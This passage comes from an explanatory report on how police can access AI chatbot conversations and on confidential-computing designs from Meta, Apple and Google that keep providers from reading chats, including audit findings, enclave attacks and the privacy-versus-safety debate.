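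The requirements depend on the type of data, as they do in the United States. A prosecutor can order the release of a user's basic details for any crime. An order for the text of messages needs a judge's approval, and the crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for some offences such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. In Germany, ordinary criminal damage carries at most two years, so police investigating the windscreen could use such an order to learn who owned a ChatGPT account, but not to read the chats. They could still look for the chats on the suspect's phone under German law.

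It is unclear whether the regulation covers chatbots. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, which an ordinary assistant does not do. It also applies to services that store or process data for users, if storage is "a defining component". A provider could argue that storage is incidental to answering questions, but this would be difficult if its assistant saves every conversation by default and draws on old ones.

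American law could also conflict with such an order. If the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, it generally forbids an American provider from giving the content of chats directly to a foreign government without an agreement between the two countries. In such a conflict, the regulation lets the provider object, and a court in the investigator's country decides whether to uphold the order. If the Act does not apply, OpenAI would lose that objection, so a ruling in California could make it easier for European police to obtain Europeans' chats.

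## AI services built so that the provider cannot read the chat

Police and opponents in lawsuits can get a chat from a provider because the provider holds a readable copy. A few services are now designed so that the provider has no such copy. If the employee asked one of them about her chest pains, her question would pass through the provider's data centre, but its staff should be unable to read it.

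### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

WhatsApp and Signal protect messages between people with end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, and the company carrying it cannot read it. An AI assistant doesn't fit this arrangement because the recipient is a model, which is usually too large to run on a phone. It runs on the provider's servers and needs the unscrambled text to produce a reply.

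Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but their methods are far too slow to run an AI assistant. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) write that these methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature. Answering a prompt takes millions to billions of times more computation.

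Confidential computing is the practical substitute. The server decrypts the prompt only inside an enclave, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. The phone treats this enclave, instead of the company, as the other end of the conversation.

### How the phone checks the server

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last revised in October 2026, describes the sequence for its own system:

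1. WhatsApp on the user's phone obtains a token showing that the request comes from a genuine copy of the app, without showing whose it is. It then connects through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay removes the phone's internet address before passing the request to Meta.
2. The phone sends a random number. The enclave replies with a report, called an attestation, which the server's AMD processor has signed. The report vouches for a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, the random number, and one half of a new pair of keys. The other half stays in the enclave.
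3. The phone checks that AMD's certificates support the signature, that the random number is its own, and that Cloudflare, a third company, has logged the fingerprint. If any check fails, the phone does not send the prompt.
4. The phone and the enclave use the new keys to agree on a secret that nobody else has, and the phone encrypts the prompt with it.
5. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and sends back an encrypted answer. It stores nothing, so the phone has to send the earlier conversation again with each new question.

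The fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from the software. Altering a single character of the software changes the hash. If Meta secretly added a line that copied every prompt to another server, the hash would no longer match a logged version, and phones would stop connecting. Meta could log the altered version, but researchers could then examine it and find the extra line.

The phone therefore verifies which software is running, but someone else has to check that it is safe. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. It can also delay a release, typically for up to 90 days, if the release contains a security fix that a supplier has not yet announced.

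### Meta, Apple, Google and smaller services

Meta first used this system in 2025 to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. On 13 May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, which extends the system to whole conversations with its assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) mentions health, loans and careers as possible subjects. Incognito Chat handles only text, and the assistant loses the conversation when the user leaves the chat. It protects users much better than a temporary chat in ChatGPT, which OpenAI receives in readable form and can keep for 30 days.

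Web search deliberately sends some data outside the protected system. When the model needs current information, it can write up to five search queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, and send them in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward them to a search engine. Meta does not link the queries to the user's identity, and users can view them or switch search off. A query within the limit can still reveal sensitive details, such as "can stress from a performance plan cause a month of chest pains" (63 characters). Meta designed the model to include as little as possible in each query, so a manager's name is less likely to appear in one, though it still could.

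Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to handle itself. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple requires that personal data never be available to anyone but the user, "not even to Apple staff". Trail of Bits, a security firm, considered the design far better than many others in its outside assessment, *PCC* (2024). It cautioned that the promise to retain nothing can hold for answering requests but probably not for training a model on them.

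Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In 2026 Apple began extending it to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel hardware, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple promises to publish all the software for inspection and keeps a ledger of the Google machines it uses. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the proof must rely on hardware from at least two independent makers, so that a single dishonest manufacturer could not forge it.

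Google introduced a similarly named system, Private AI Compute, in late 2025. Google says Pixel phones use it for features such as summaries of recordings. In the version that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, Google's internal control system, rather than the phone, checked the attestation and authorised the server. The phone relied on a key that Google had built into its software. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations. Until it does, users have to trust Google more than WhatsApp users have to trust Meta.

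Smaller companies can build on the same principle. One example is Confer, a chatbot from Signal's creator, Moxie Marlinspike. Developers can also use OpenPCC, an open-source framework for private AI services (InfoQ, 2025). Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, lists the components as anonymous authorisation, attestation and public software records. Attestation arguably matters more for a little-known company because users have less reason to trust its promises, but fewer researchers are likely to examine its software.

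### What reviewers and attackers found

An attestation is useful only if it covers everything that could affect the enclave. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit of Meta's system that found 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the server loaded a settings file after taking the software's fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used the file to run code that recorded every message, and phones would still have accepted the attestation. In another, nothing tied an attestation to a particular connection, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have reused its attestation on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the phone in the attestation.

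Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, giving its reasons. A separate audit by NCC Group (2025), which worked mainly from the source code, brought the total to 49, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Audits are meant to find faults, so that number is less alarming than it sounds, but it does show how easily a company with less outside scrutiny could get such a system wrong.

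Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a memory chip and its slot. SecurityWeek reports that the parts cost under $1,000. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled text, so someone watching the memory can gradually learn which scrambled text matches which data. The researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations, the proof that phones rely on, which would let an attacker forge them.

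An attacker also has to take control of the server's operating system, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes, so nobody can carry out this attack purely over the internet. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Other attacks needed only software, including CacheWarp, which defeated part of AMD's protection in 2023, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

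Meta publishes the identities of its authorised machines, which should stop an attacker from using a key stolen from a processor bought elsewhere. Its anonymous routing also makes it hard to steer a chosen user to a tampered machine. But confidential computing is supposed to protect users from the operator, and Meta, which owns the data centres, is in the best position to open the machines.

Anderson and colleagues similarly found that Google protects users' data strongly against a rogue administrator, but could still expose it if the organisation decided to. This protection is an improvement on an ordinary chatbot, whose provider can routinely read conversations.

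Users also have to trust the chip maker. InfoQ quotes a commenter who warns that the manufacturer holds the keys and could choose, or be forced, to share access. Meta's paper treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as out of scope. Apple's rule about two independent makers is the best answer of the three, though it doesn't help if both makers are in a country whose government can compel them.

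Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) stress in the EFF article *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that end-to-end encryption helps give messages mathematical guarantees. An enclave, by contrast, depends on engineering that companies have to keep repairing.

### What stays exposed

Running a model on one's own computer removes the provider. The drawback is lower quality on demanding tasks, which need larger models in the cloud, according to a VentureBeat comparison. But programs for running local models often save conversations on the disk, where police with a warrant for the laptop could find them. An opponent in a lawsuit could also request them like any other document.

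Under zero data retention, the provider's systems can still read each prompt, and the customer relies on a contract that requires the provider to discard it. The provider can withdraw this option, as Anthropic did for its best models in June 2026.

| Way of using AI | Who can read the chat while the model answers | Whom the user has to trust | What can still expose the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Nobody else, if the hardware and software work as designed | The chip makers, the people who review the software, and the provider not to tamper with its machines | Web searches, the user's device, and any chat the user reports to the provider |
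| A model on one's own computer | Only the user | The makers of the software on that computer | Saved chats and backups |
| Zero data retention | The provider's systems | The provider to keep its contract | The customer's own log |

None of these methods protects the device, so an employer's monitoring software on a work laptop can still capture an employee's question before it is encrypted. On a phone, Incognito Chat clears the conversation between sessions, so a compromised device leaks less, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. WhatsApp also lets users generate a report of what they have sent to the private system, so that they or researchers can check Meta's claims. This feature is off by default, and using it saves a record of a conversation the employee wanted deleted.

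Meta still knows who has a WhatsApp account and which phone number they use. For some features, the phone connects directly to the enclave after the first anonymous contact, so Meta may see the phone's internet address, but not the text of the chat.

Connected tools can expose far more. Constantin (2026) reports in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* that Whittaker, Signal's president, calls AI agents such as Copilot a backdoor to private data. An agent with access to a phone can read messages after the phone has decrypted them. If the employee let a private assistant send an email to a cardiologist, the email company would have a copy, even if the enclave protected the conversation.

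Moving to Incognito Chat also wouldn't release the employee from her duty to preserve evidence if she already expects to sue.

### Whether providers should build this

Two months before Meta's announcement, Christakis proposed a similar option called Sealed Mode. The provider would not train on these chats, use them for advertising, or let staff read them except in narrow cases with the user's consent. Any personalisation would stay inside the sealed system, and technical limits would enforce these rules. He calls this a move from "promise-based to constraint-based" privacy. Incognito Chat goes further in one respect, since it has no memory of past conversations.

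The main advantage of a technical constraint is that the provider cannot quietly change how it handles chats it never had. In 2025 Anthropic introduced five-year retention of chats for training, and a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it had promised to delete. Neither could affect a conversation that the company could not read and did not store.

A company can still withdraw this protection. On 8 May 2026, five days before announcing Incognito Chat, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram direct messages. Meta said few people used it, according to Christakis and Swire's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). But ending a private mode affects only later conversations, while a new policy or court order can apply to chats already stored.

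The drawback is that the provider cannot see threats and so cannot respond to them. OpenAI's staff could debate whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account only because they could read its chats. If the provider could not read the chats, no reviewer would notice a person planning a murder or describing the abuse of a child.

Safety software can still run inside the enclave. Christakis and Swire describe how Meta trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, while separate classifiers check prompts and answers and can block them. The assistant can direct a suicidal user to help, and the system can temporarily stop answering someone who keeps trying to get round its rules. These checks can withhold bomb instructions without revealing to Meta who asked, but they cannot warn the intended victim. They will also miss some requests disguised as fiction, as classifiers do in ordinary chatbots. Because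 the server retains nothing, they are poorly suited to catching attacks spread over many sessions, which Anthropic cited in defence of its 30-day rule.

Checks on the user's own phone could fill part of this gap, because the phone could keep a longer record than the server. A check might detect that someone's messages had become more desperate over a month and suggest a helpline. It would do little about a user who wanted to hurt others unless the phone reported them, but then the chat would no longer be private, and governments would probably ask for reports on other subjects too.

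Christakis and Swire also point out that police have many other sources, including location records, device data and cloud backups. Police can still search a suspect's phone. This is a good reply about solving past crimes but a weaker one about preventing new ones, because police need some first warning before they look at anyone's location records.

Victims may also lose evidence. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits rely heavily on records of what ChatGPT told the shooter. If an assistant encouraged a suicide in an unreadable chat, the family might never find out. Jungco (2026), in *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, asks who can scrutinise an AI whose conversations nobody can see. Christakis and Swire add that a provider faces less legal liability if it doesn't know what its users' chats contain, so Meta has a motive beyond its users' privacy. They suggest moving accountability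 to the design stage. Regulators could, for instance, have outsiders test how the model and its classifiers respond to simulated users in crisis before a company releases them. Such tests would catch common failures, but a particular family could not learn from them what happened in its own case.

An optional private mode for adults seems justified even though providers would miss some warnings of harm. A careful criminal can already run a model at home, and people planning violence do not always choose the most private tool. The Tumbler Ridge shooter used ordinary ChatGPT accounts even after OpenAI had banned her once. Providers would miss many more warnings if every chat were unreadable by default. The case for a private mode is weaker for children, since parents and providers have more reason to intervene. Nobody can measure how much harm the missed warnings would allow, because providers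 don't publish how often their reports to the police prevent harm.

Christakis and Swire leave open whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI will offer something similar in their own chatbots. Engineering no longer seems to be the obstacle, but under Meta's design those companies would have to stop training on chats and remembering them, and memory is one of the features they promote most heavily. Competition may still push them to adopt such a design. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, reports that Meta is making privacy central to new products, including its assistant Muse.
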